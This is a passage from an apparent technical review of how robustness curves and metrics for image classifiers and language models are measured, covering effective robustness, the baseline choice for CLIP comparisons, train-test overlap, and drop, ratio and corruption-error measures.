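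A change of test items does not always affect networks unequally. When Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was almost exactly what the trend among the other networks predicted, so adversarial training seems to have made little difference for that change of items. A change in the mix of classes, or in how closely the items resemble one network's training data, is more likely to affect the networks unequally.

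### Four ways to assign items

Whether a comparison is safe depends on which networks and levels share items. The table shows which claims remain valid if the sets of items may differ in difficulty:

| Claim | Same items throughout | Items differ by level, networks share them | Items differ by network, levels share them | Items differ by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which network is ahead at one level | Yes | Yes, on that level's items | No | No |
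| Size of the gap at one level | Yes | Yes, on that level's items | No | No |
| Slope of each curve | Yes | No | Yes, on that network's items | No |
| Level at which accuracy halves | Yes | No | Yes, on that network's items | No |
| Where the curves cross | Yes | Only if new items affect both networks alike | No | No |

If the tester uses the same items throughout, all five claims are valid for those items. The choice of scale still matters when the tester compares slopes, as Kim and colleagues' results show.

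When the items differ by level but the networks share them, the tester can rank the networks at each level and measure the gap between them. The slopes are unreliable, and so is the level at which accuracy halves. *Walking Noise* (2022), which studies noise inside a network's computations, measures robustness with a version of this halving point, the noise level at which accuracy is midway between its maximum and chance. For a network with ten classes and a maximum accuracy of 90%, the midpoint is 50%. Suppose its accuracy on fixed items would be 60% at level 2 and 40% at level 3, so that the curve would pass 50% about halfway between them. If the items at level 2 are hard enough to lower accuracy by 10 points, the curve reaches 50% at level 2 instead. Those items would not change the midpoint of a second network that reaches it between levels 4 and 5, so only the first network would look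 less robust.

The crossing point is less fragile than the slopes. Two networks have equal accuracy where their curves cross, so if new items lower both logits by the same amount, the accuracies stay equal. But the crossing can move or disappear if the new items favour one network. In the example with trucks and cats, the control network is ahead at both levels. If the tester had kept the level 0 mix of three quarters trucks, the control network would have fallen from 90% to 74% and the noise-trained network from 88% to 78%, and the curves would have crossed.

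When each network has its own items, reused at every noise level, each curve correctly describes one network on one set of items, but the slopes may not be comparable. Suppose two identical networks are tested separately, one on items it answers with 95% accuracy and the other on items 1.2 logits harder, where its accuracy is 85.1%. Noise that reduces both logits by 1 lowers accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on the easier items and 17.3 on the harder ones. One curve is then more than twice as steep as the other, even though the networks are equally robust.

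If the test items differ both between networks and between levels, any difference between two points on the graph could come from the items, so none of the five claims is safe. Drawing large random samples of items from a single pool reduces this risk.

### Subtracting each network's baseline curve

Economists often face a similar problem when they estimate the effect of a policy that only some regions adopt. Their standard method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the regions without the policy from the change in the regions with it. This method relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the policy, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020, *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*).

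The argument that composition effects cancel depends on an assumption of the same form, that without any perturbation both networks' accuracies would change by the same number of points from one batch to the next. The assumption fails in both examples, where the changes are −9.9 and −25.4 points for the 95% and 80% networks, and 0 and −12 points for the networks tested on trucks and cats.

An economist can't observe what would have happened without the policy. A tester can simply remove the noise and run the networks again, which gives a better formula:

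D(s) = [A(r₁, s, T_s) − A(r₁, 0, T_s)] − [A(r₂, s, T_s) − A(r₂, 0, T_s)]

Each bracket is the perturbation's effect on one network, which is negative when the network loses points. A positive D(s) means the network from regime r₁ loses fewer points to the perturbation.

There is no perturbation for the 95% and 80% networks, so each network's measured accuracy equals its baseline and D(s) is correctly zero. For trucks and cats, with the noise-trained network as r₁, the formula gives (66 − 76) − (74 − 90) = 6 points, correctly favouring the noise-trained network. Subtracting accuracy at level 0 instead would give (66 − 88) − (74 − 90) = −6 points, making the wrong network appear more robust.

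The formula needs no assumption about composition effects, because the baselines measure them. Its result describes the items at level s. To treat it as a general difference in robustness, or to compare it with the result at another level, the tester must assume that the difference between the two perturbation effects would be the same on other items. This holds for trucks and cats only because the example gives each network the same loss on both classes. It fails for the 95% and 80% networks if noise now lowers both their logits by 1:

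| | Loss to noise, first batch | Loss to noise, harder batch |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 7.5 points | 17.3 points |
| Network 2 | 20.5 points | 23.9 points |
| D(s), with network 1 as r₁ | 13.0 points | 6.6 points |

The noise and the networks are the same in both columns, but D(s) is only half as large on the harder batch. If the tester used harder items at stronger noise levels, the harder items alone would make network 1's advantage seem to shrink.

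Replacing each accuracy in the formula with its logit gives zero for both batches, but this works because the example defines the damage in logits. In general, the choice of scale is an assumption. *A simple distributional difference-in-differences estimator for univariate and bivariate outcomes* (2024) makes a similar assumption for economic data, that the effects of group and time are additive on a transformed probability scale. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that it will often be unclear which scale gives parallel trends.

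Accuracy is not exempt from this problem, despite a result from Roth and Sant'Anna about outcomes with only two possible values. They show that if such outcomes have parallel trends on one scale, they have parallel trends on every increasing rescaling of the two values. A network's individual answers are either right or wrong, so the result covers rescaling them, such as scoring them 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1. It does not cover the logit, which transforms the average of many answers.

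### Floor and ceiling effects

When accuracy is near 100% or near chance level, the slope of a curve is a poor guide to how much the perturbation has disturbed the network.

When accuracy is close to 100%, it can hide a difference in how steeply two networks decline as noise increases. Suppose mild noise lowers one network's logit by 0.5 and another's by 1.5. On items that both networks classify with 99.5% accuracy, the losses are 0.3 and 1.7 points, which a tester with a few hundred photographs could easily miss. On items that both classify with 80% accuracy, the losses are 9.2 and 32.8 points. A tester who uses very easy items at the first few noise levels and harder ones later could therefore conclude that the second network withstands mild noise and then suddenly fails.

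A floor on accuracy can create a difference in how much two networks decline. In a test with 16 equally common categories, noise strong enough to make both networks guess at random reduces their accuracy to about 6.25%. A network that started at 95% then loses 88.75 points, and one that started at 40% loses 33.75. The second has the flatter curve only because it had less accuracy to lose. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe the same pattern in memory experiments. After a long enough delay people recall almost nothing, so large initial differences between groups must shrink, and this doesn't show that the better group forgets faster.

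Logits make differences near 100% easier to see, but they do not correct for a floor at chance. The logit scale has its lower limit at 0% accuracy, whereas guessing keeps accuracy at 6.25%, a logit of −2.71. The two networks therefore lose 5.65 and 2.30 logits in falling to chance, and the one that started higher still appears less robust. Subtracting each network's baseline curve doesn't help either, because the losses are unequal even when each network is tested on the same items with and without noise.

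Wagenmakers and colleagues also warn that small differences are very hard to detect when scores are at chance or at the ceiling, so a test that finds no difference there doesn't establish that the scores are equal. If two robustness curves meet at 6.25%, the noise may simply have been too strong for both networks.

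## Test sets that match one network's training data better than another's

Two networks can take exactly the same test from unequal starting positions, because the test items may resemble one network's training data more than the other's. Suppose network A learned from photographs on Flickr and network B from photographs in shopping catalogues. Each scores 80% on new photographs from its own source. On photographs from anywhere else its logit is 1 lower, which is an accuracy of 59.5%. A tester tries both networks on old photographs from a museum archive, which are unfamiliar to both:

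| | Flickr photographs | Catalogue photographs | Archive photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Network B | 59.5% | 80% | 59.5% |

Networks A and B are equally accurate on the archive, but which one looks more robust depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the Flickr photographs, A loses 20.5 points on the archive and B loses none, so B looks more robust. A looks more robust if the baseline is the catalogue photographs. The Flickr set is in-distribution for A (it comes from the same distribution as A's training data) and out-of-distribution for B. B's accuracy drops less between the Flickr set and the archive because its Flickr score already includes the loss from unfamiliar images.

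This problem became important when researchers began comparing networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on images from the web. The best known of the web-trained networks is CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. It can classify a photograph "zero-shot", without training on labelled examples, by finding which phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", fits it best. CLIP's accuracy falls by about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, half as much as that of most ImageNet networks.

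### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure that researchers usually use to compare such networks. The paper starts with two imaginary networks, one whose score falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a new one, and another whose score falls from 90% to 76%. The second network does slightly better on the new set, but a network that scores 90% on the standard set ought to do well on other test sets too.

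Effective robustness is a network's out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicts. A researcher calculates it in four steps:

1. Test many ordinary networks on both sets.
2. Convert all the accuracies to logits.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the out-of-distribution logit from the in-distribution logit.
4. Convert the line's prediction for the network of interest back to an accuracy, and subtract it from that network's actual out-of-distribution accuracy.

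If x is an in-distribution accuracy, w and b are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit is the inverse of the logit, the prediction is

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

and the effective robustness of a network f is

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

If the line had w = 1 and b = −0.7, it would predict 66.5% for the network that starts at 80% and 81.7% for the one that starts at 90%. Their effective robustness would be 8.5 and −5.7 points.

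Because the slope comes from measurements, the researcher doesn't have to assume that harder items lower every network's accuracy by the same number of points or logits. The line estimates how much an ordinary network of a given accuracy loses when the items change.

A network can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the out-of-distribution accuracy of a network with some special training minus that of the same network without it. On one set of videos, they compared accuracy on single frames with accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version.

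Few of the study's 204 networks scored above the line on unmodified photographs from new sources. The main exceptions had much more training data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2 and similar sets, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23, so the quantity of data alone doesn't explain the exceptions. Training on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as 1/32, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

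### Where the straight line holds

Effective robustness means little unless ordinary networks lie close to a line. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 trained networks, using the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution scores that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 0.997 |
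| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 0.940 |
| Wildlife cameras, after training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, length of training or number of training images moved it along the line. Even old methods such as nearest-neighbour classification followed the same line as deep networks.

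The line fails on several test sets, including the tumour images in the previous section. On the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest, so there was no single prediction to compare all the networks with. CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise also departs from the pattern, which is a problem for robustness curves because Gaussian noise is such a common perturbation. In a simplified mathematical model, Miller and colleagues traced this partly to the covariance of the shift, meaning how it makes pixel values vary together. A tester using effective robustness for a noise curve should check the fit at every noise level.

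ImageNet-A is a test set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on this set. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. A plot of the two accuracies therefore bends sharply at ResNet-50, and one straight line can't describe it.

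### Two baselines that give opposite answers

Researchers comparing CLIP with ordinary networks had used ImageNet accuracy as the line's horizontal axis. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this choice affects the comparison. It compared 36 networks trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP networks trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and used ImageNet-V2 as the out-of-distribution test set.

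With ImageNet as the baseline set on the horizontal axis, the line for the YFCC networks was above the line for the ImageNet networks over nearly the whole range, so YFCC training seemed to make networks more robust. The researchers then made a baseline set from YFCC photographs held out of training. With this baseline, the ImageNet networks' line was mostly higher, although the networks and their ImageNet-V2 scores were the same in both plots. As with the Flickr and catalogue photographs, each group looked more robust when the baseline set was unlike its training data.

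Shi and colleagues proposed using both baselines at once. If x and y are a network's accuracies on the two sets, the prediction becomes a plane instead of a line:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

The new effective robustness is again the actual out-of-distribution accuracy minus the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

Fitting a plane requires networks with many different combinations of the two accuracies. The researchers trained ordinary ResNet classifiers on ImageNet, and CLIP networks on YFCC-15M and on 15 million images from LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. They also trained networks on samples of 5 to 50% of each collection and on mixtures of two collections, and added a few vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They used 103 networks to compare ImageNet with YFCC, 54 of them trained on mixtures, and 107 to compare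 ImageNet with LAION, 56 of them trained on mixtures.

YFCC and LAION images come with captions instead of class labels. The researchers labeled an image with an ImageNet class if its tags or caption matched only that class, and kept 50 test images for each class with enough matches. This produced 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408 classes. No one checked the labels by hand, so some are probably wrong.

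There were four out-of-distribution sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch (black and white sketches), ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) and ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds). Averaged over all four, the effective robustness in points was:

| Networks | ImageNet baseline only | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
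| Trained on ImageNet, compared with YFCC | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on ImageNet, compared with LAION | −5.05 | −0.02 |

The prediction also improved for the networks in the LAION comparison. R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch. The average prediction error on ImageNet-R fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. In a similar comparison of 148 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, the average advantage of the ImageNet networks shrank from 2.58 points to 0.04.

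Part of this improvement is automatic. Adding a second predictor never makes a least-squares fit worse, and the data used to fit the plane include the networks under comparison, which pulls their average residual towards zero. But an irrelevant predictor would hardly raise R² from 0.216 to 0.982 across 107 networks, so the second accuracy is clearly informative. The zero for LAION is also an average of results that vary by test set, including 1.77 points on ObjectNet and −1.10 on ImageNet-Sketch.

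### Networks outside the fit

A harder test is whether the plane predicts networks that played no part in fitting it. Shi and colleagues tried several kinds. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, here trained on about 400 million LAION images. SLIP adds a task in which the network matches altered copies of the same image. The researchers also took their own CLIP networks and fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further on ImageNet. For WiSE-FT, they averaged the network's internal weights from before and after fine-tuning. Some of the results were:

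| Network and training data | Test set | ImageNet baseline only | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, LAION | ImageNet-R | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| SLIP, YFCC | ImageNet-R | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| SLIP, YFCC | ObjectNet | 14.8 | 5.0 |
| WiSE-FT, LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The second baseline removed most of OpenCLIP's apparent advantage, but a sizeable 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. The plane came from networks that had seen at most 15 million LAION images, so it may be less accurate for OpenCLIP, which had seen about 400 million. The second baseline increased the estimated robustness of the fine-tuned networks on sketches. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about SLIP and WiSE-FT, because both methods may change what counts as the network's training distribution.

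They list other limits. A researcher must know what data every network trained on, which rules out many commercial systems. The two baseline sets should resemble each other more than either resembles the out-of-distribution set. A plane makes sense only if each group of networks follows its own line. A set such as ImageNet-Sketch may not be out-of-distribution at all for a network trained on the web, and adding a baseline doesn't correct for that.

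The method is also unreliable for comparing networks within one group. Among the 14 LAION networks, the ranking by two baselines on ImageNet-V2 tended to be the reverse of the ranking by the LAION baseline alone (rank correlation −0.49). When all the networks have the same training data, Shi and colleagues recommend the two-baseline measure only as a supplement.

### A confound or part of the effect

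Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP's robustness was real and came from its diverse training data. They considered five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the wording of the phrases used at test time, and CLIP's contrastive loss, which rewards matching each image with its caption.

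To test whether captions made CLIP more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP network on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their class labels. At a given accuracy on the ImageNet test set, both kinds of network had roughly the same accuracy on the shifted test sets, well below that of the original CLIP, so captions alone did not produce CLIP's gain in robustness.

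They also tried the reverse, keeping the YFCC photographs and discarding nearly all the language. They trained a network first on the photographs alone and then on class labels extracted from the captions. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the out-of-distribution sets. A CLIP network trained on the same photographs with full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two networks had similar effective robustness, and both had more than networks trained on ImageNet. Changes to the wording and the loss also made little difference.

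Fang and colleagues measured all of this against ImageNet accuracy alone. This matters little when two networks were trained on the same images, because the baseline set matches both networks' training images equally well, so their evidence against captions as the cause is sound. Their comparison between YFCC and ImageNet is weaker, because it is the one affected by the reversal that Shi and colleagues found. The size of the gain, and even its direction on ImageNet-V2, depends on the baseline set.

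The gain may still be real. Training data affects a network's accuracy on both sketches and LAION photographs. If a network learns something from web images that helps with both, then holding LAION accuracy constant removes part of that benefit along with the bias.

The Flickr and catalogue networks show that zero effective robustness can't settle the question. In the original example, both networks score 59.5% on the archive. If x is Flickr accuracy and y is catalogue accuracy, a plane with w_x = w_y = 0.5 and b = −0.5 predicts both scores exactly. Now suppose catalogue training does help with old photographs, so that network B still scores 59.5% on the archive but network A scores only 35.1%. A plane with w_x = 0, w_y = 1 and b = −1 also predicts both scores exactly. Stronger and weaker networks would fit the same planes if the gaps in logits stayed the same. Effective robustness is therefore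 zero for both networks in both cases, even though B is 24 points ahead in the second, because the plane's weights account for B's advantage and leave no residual.

The right control depends on the claim. The second baseline removes a confound when the question is whether CLIP's training method adds robustness beyond what its data provides. Fang and Shi largely agree that the method adds little. But someone choosing which images to train on wants to measure the difference between data sets, and the second baseline may remove much of it. Reporting raw accuracy on the out-of-distribution set alongside both measures shows readers what the adjustment removed.

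### Overlap between test items and training data

Researchers can partly avoid having to choose a baseline by changing the training data and retraining the network. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* to find out whether CLIP had in effect already seen the test images.

To some extent it had. They found near-duplicates in LAION of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. But ImageNet networks have a similar advantage on their home test. About 2.7% of ImageNet's validation images have near-duplicates in its training set, and only 0.14% have them in LAION. (Geirhos and colleagues took their test images from ImageNet's training set, which makes the overlap complete for networks trained on it.)

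A network trained on LAION classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no similar image in LAION. The duplicated sketches made up 3.1% of the test set, so even if duplication caused the whole 34-point difference, it would raise overall accuracy by only about 1 point. Images that are similar without being copies could matter more. For each sketch, the researchers therefore removed every LAION image that resembled it more closely than the most similar image in ImageNet's training set did. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images.

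Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so a gap of about 30 points remained. The researchers had also added all of ImageNet's training images to the LAION data, so this network's training data matched the ImageNet baseline better than most CLIP networks' data does. A poor match to the baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though ImageNet still made up less than 1% of the combined data.

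The procedure removed close matches but not sketches in general, so a network could still learn from sketches of cats after the closest match to a test sketch of a dog was removed. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches) or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. By a cautious count, renditions made up at least 7.9% of the LAION images and 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. In the 2023 version of LAION, from which close matches to six test sets had been removed, the share was still at least 6.4%, or about 12 million images.

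They then trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that the classifier had identified as natural, and it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that training images of the same kind as the test images explain a significant part of CLIP's performance, and that training on web data only creates "the illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. The evidence for the first claim is strong, because the researchers changed the training data itself. Whether the generalisation is an illusion depends more on what robustness should mean. A CLIP network with millions of drawings in its training data is better at recognising drawings, but its score doesn't indicate how well it would handle a style it has never seen.

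### Perturbations seen in training

The same ambiguity affects artificial perturbations, including those in ordinary robustness curves. ImageNet-C, a standard test, adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. These distortions are new to a network trained only on clean ImageNet images. But *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that images with similar flaws are easy to find in the web dataset LAION, so the training data of a network trained on web images probably included them.

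The researchers built a replacement, LAION-C, with six deliberately strange distortions. One rebuilds the photograph using small pictures as tiles, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Each distortion has five strengths, and the same 273 photographs in each of 16 classes appear at every strength. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C is about 40. The researchers computed that distance with a CLIP network, so it isn't fully independent of the kind of network under test, but their other evidence also suggests that LAION-C is farther from LAION.

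Li and colleagues then fine-tuned one large network on over 336,000 ImageNet training images with the new distortions. Their purpose was to check that the distorted photographs were still recognisable, but the results also show how much exposure in training can change a robustness curve:

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
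| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Baseline accuracy barely moved, while accuracy under distortion rose by 10 to 43 points. A baseline curve would therefore not show that one of two networks had trained on the perturbation, and neither would using the same items at every level. Only examining the training data would show this. Such gains may not carry over to other perturbations, as with the salt-and-pepper training of Geirhos and colleagues.

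Results on LAION-C also complicate the claim that web-trained networks only appear robust. The best of 58 networks matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on most of the distortions, which were probably absent from the networks' training data. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of real progress in handling unexpected images. That is compatible with the 2024 result on renditions, since a network may handle a new kind of damage to a photograph and still need drawings in its training data to recognise drawings. But the 58 networks differ in size and design as well as in training data, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the progress comes from training on the web.

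## Adjusting for baseline accuracy with drops, ratios and correctly classified items

Measuring effective robustness requires results from dozens of ordinary networks. Many studies use a simpler measure, either the difference or the ratio between a network's accuracy under perturbation and its clean accuracy. The difference and the ratio can give conflicting results.

Suppose noise lowers network A's accuracy from 90% to 72% and network B's from 60% to 48% on the same photographs. B is more robust by the drop in accuracy, since it loses 12 points and A loses 18. They are equally robust by the ratio of noisy to original accuracy, which is 0.8 for both.

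### Drops and ratios

Let p₀ be a network's clean accuracy and p_s its accuracy at strength s, both as fractions. *RobustFormer* (2024), which tests networks on noisy images and videos, reports two measures side by side:

absolute robustness = 1 − (p₀ − p_s)

relative robustness = 1 − (p₀ − p_s) / p₀ = p_s / p₀

One measure is 1 minus the absolute drop, and another is the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy. The names vary between papers. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) lists the ratio as a "robustness score" and uses "relative robustness" for the measure of Taori and colleagues, which compares a network with and without special training. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of pathology images, the "relative corruption error" is the average error on corrupted images divided by the network's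 own clean error.

For networks A and B the measures give:

| Measure | Network A | Network B | Which looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under noise | 72% | 48% | A |
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 12 points | B |
| Ratio of accuracies | 0.80 | 0.80 | Equal |
| Loss in logits | 1.25 | 0.49 | B |
| Noisy error divided by clean error | 2.8 | 1.3 | B |

The measures define equal robustness differently. Two networks are equally robust by the absolute drop if noise lowers their accuracy by the same number of percentage points. They are equally robust by the ratio if noise lowers their accuracy by the same fraction, and by the difference in logits if noise divides their odds of a correct answer by the same factor.

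Making a measure relative isn't enough to remove the influence of a model's base accuracy. Dividing the drop by clean accuracy makes networks A and B equal, whereas dividing it by clean error makes A look far worse. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) prefers a relative difference in error to a plain one on the grounds that only the plain difference depends on base accuracy, which is too optimistic.

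### ImageNet-C's corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, introduced ImageNet-C together with two measures that use a reference network, AlexNet. If E_s is a network's error at severity s of one corruption, its corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error E₀ at each severity, so it compares drops:

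relative CE = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Averaging over the 15 corruption types gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE. Both are percentages, with AlexNet at 100, and lower is better. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) doesn't divide by AlexNet's values, so its "relative mCE" is an average drop.

Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose noise raises a reference network's error from 50% to 80%, network A's from 10% to 28%, and network B's from 40% to 52%. A does better on corruption error, with 28/80 (35%) against B's 52/80 (65%), but worse on relative corruption error, with 18/30 (60%) against B's 12/30 (40%).

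The same thing happened with real networks. According to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which replaced the 2018 version, the much more accurate ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more between clean and corrupted images. The paper concludes that the gains in corruption robustness from AlexNet to ResNet are "mostly explained by accuracy improvements" and that robustness itself has barely changed.

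This conclusion partly depends on the measure. Converting the published errors back to accuracies and averaging over all 15 corruptions gives approximately:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy under corruption | 21% | 39% |
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 37 points |
| Loss in logits | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Ratio of accuracies | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The drop and the logits support the paper's reading, but ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by the ratio. Some later networks improved on both of the paper's measures, such as ResNeXt-101, with an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. DenseNet-121 also beats ResNet-50 on both, with 73.4 and 92.8, and higher clean accuracy can't explain its advantage because its clean accuracy is 1.7 points lower.

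Dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to make corruptions of different difficulty comparable. The 2019 paper says that any baseline will do, which is true only for a single corruption, where every network's error is divided by the same number. In an average over several corruptions, the baseline determines how much each one counts. AlexNet's error is 56.5% on brightness changes and 88.6% on Gaussian noise, so a percentage point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as a point on noise. Suppose one network has errors of 30% on brightness and 70% on noise, and another has 40% and 58%. The second has the lower plain average, 49% compared with 50%. After division by AlexNet's errors, the first has the lower average, 66% compared with 68%.

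### Change of rank

Kim and colleagues give a mathematical argument for their measure, the change in a network's rank under noise. They assume that accuracy falls in nearly a straight line as noise increases. If network i has clean accuracy p_i and loses ρ_i per unit of noise, its line meets that of network j at the strength

τ* = (p_i − p_j) / (ρ_i − ρ_j)

Beyond this strength, the network with the shallower slope is more accurate. If the curves are close enough to straight, a network's change in rank is the number of networks it has overtaken minus the number that have overtaken it.

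For A and B, τ* is (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.18 − 0.12), or five times the strength of the noise in the example, where both lines reach zero accuracy. A is therefore ahead of B at every lower strength, and the two keep the same order even though their slopes differ.

In a larger group, a network's change in rank depends on the other networks. If ten others fall from 85% to 75%, A drops ten places and B doesn't drop. But if those ten fall from 55% to 50%, B is the one that drops ten places, while A keeps its rank. Kim and colleagues caution that the size of a single network's rank change does not capture its robustness, and they use rank changes to compare pairs of networks that differ in one design choice. Even for pairs, rank changes can contradict the other measures. Of the two vision transformers compared earlier, the one that rose 506 places kept 78% of its accuracy, and the one that fell two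 places kept 88%.

### Is the ratio independent of accuracy?

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) studied object detectors, networks that find objects in an image and draw boxes around them. Their main measure is the ratio, which they describe as "independent of absolute performance" and therefore suitable for comparing different models and datasets. In the same paragraph, they report that the ratio has a roughly linear relationship with accuracy and that the exceptions are mostly fine-tuned models.

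These are some of their results on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The scores are mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding the right objects in the right places:

| Detector | Clean images | Pixelated images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Pro | 61.7 | 51.8 | 0.84 |
| GLEE-Lite | 53.7 | 26.9 | 0.50 |
| FIBER-B | 49.5 | 30.8 | 0.62 |
| YOLO-World, small | 37.5 | 5.3 | 0.14 |
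| FIBER-B, fine-tuned to find objects from phrases | 15.5 | 10.9 | 0.70 |

The claim of independence is right in the narrow sense that a ratio can take any value from 0 to 1 whatever the clean score is, whereas a drop can't be larger than the clean score. The fine-tuned FIBER-B, for example, has the lowest clean score in the table and the second-highest ratio. But ratios may still rise with accuracy in practice, as the linear relationship shows, so comparing two networks' ratios isn't equivalent to comparing the networks at equal clean scores.

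The relationship has at least two possible explanations. The more accurate detectors may really be more robust. Pathak and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. GLEE-Pro and GLEE-Lite had the same training but different backbones, and their ratios differ greatly. The relationship could also come from the scale used to measure robustness. If noise lowers the logit of every network's accuracy by 1, a network at 90% falls to 76.8% and keeps 85% of its accuracy, but one at 60% falls to 35.6% and keeps only 59%. The relationship alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

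Guessing distorts the ratio in favour of the weaker network. If noise reduces two networks to guessing between two equally common answers, both fall to 50% accuracy, and the ratio is 0.56 for a network that started at 90% and 0.83 for one that started at 60%. Subtracting the chance level from each network's accuracy with and without noise before dividing gives a ratio of zero for both.

### Robustness as a by-product of accuracy

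*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that robustness mostly follows from being good at a task, at least for language models and small changes in how a question is asked. If so, much of what we remove by adjusting for baseline accuracy may be part of robustness.

One study tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to be classified as positive or negative (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each model answered each example 24 times, once for every combination of two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three text noise conditions (one with no noise) and two settings for randomness in the model's output. A model counted as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency, and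 each extra point of performance came with 1.05 more points of consistency.

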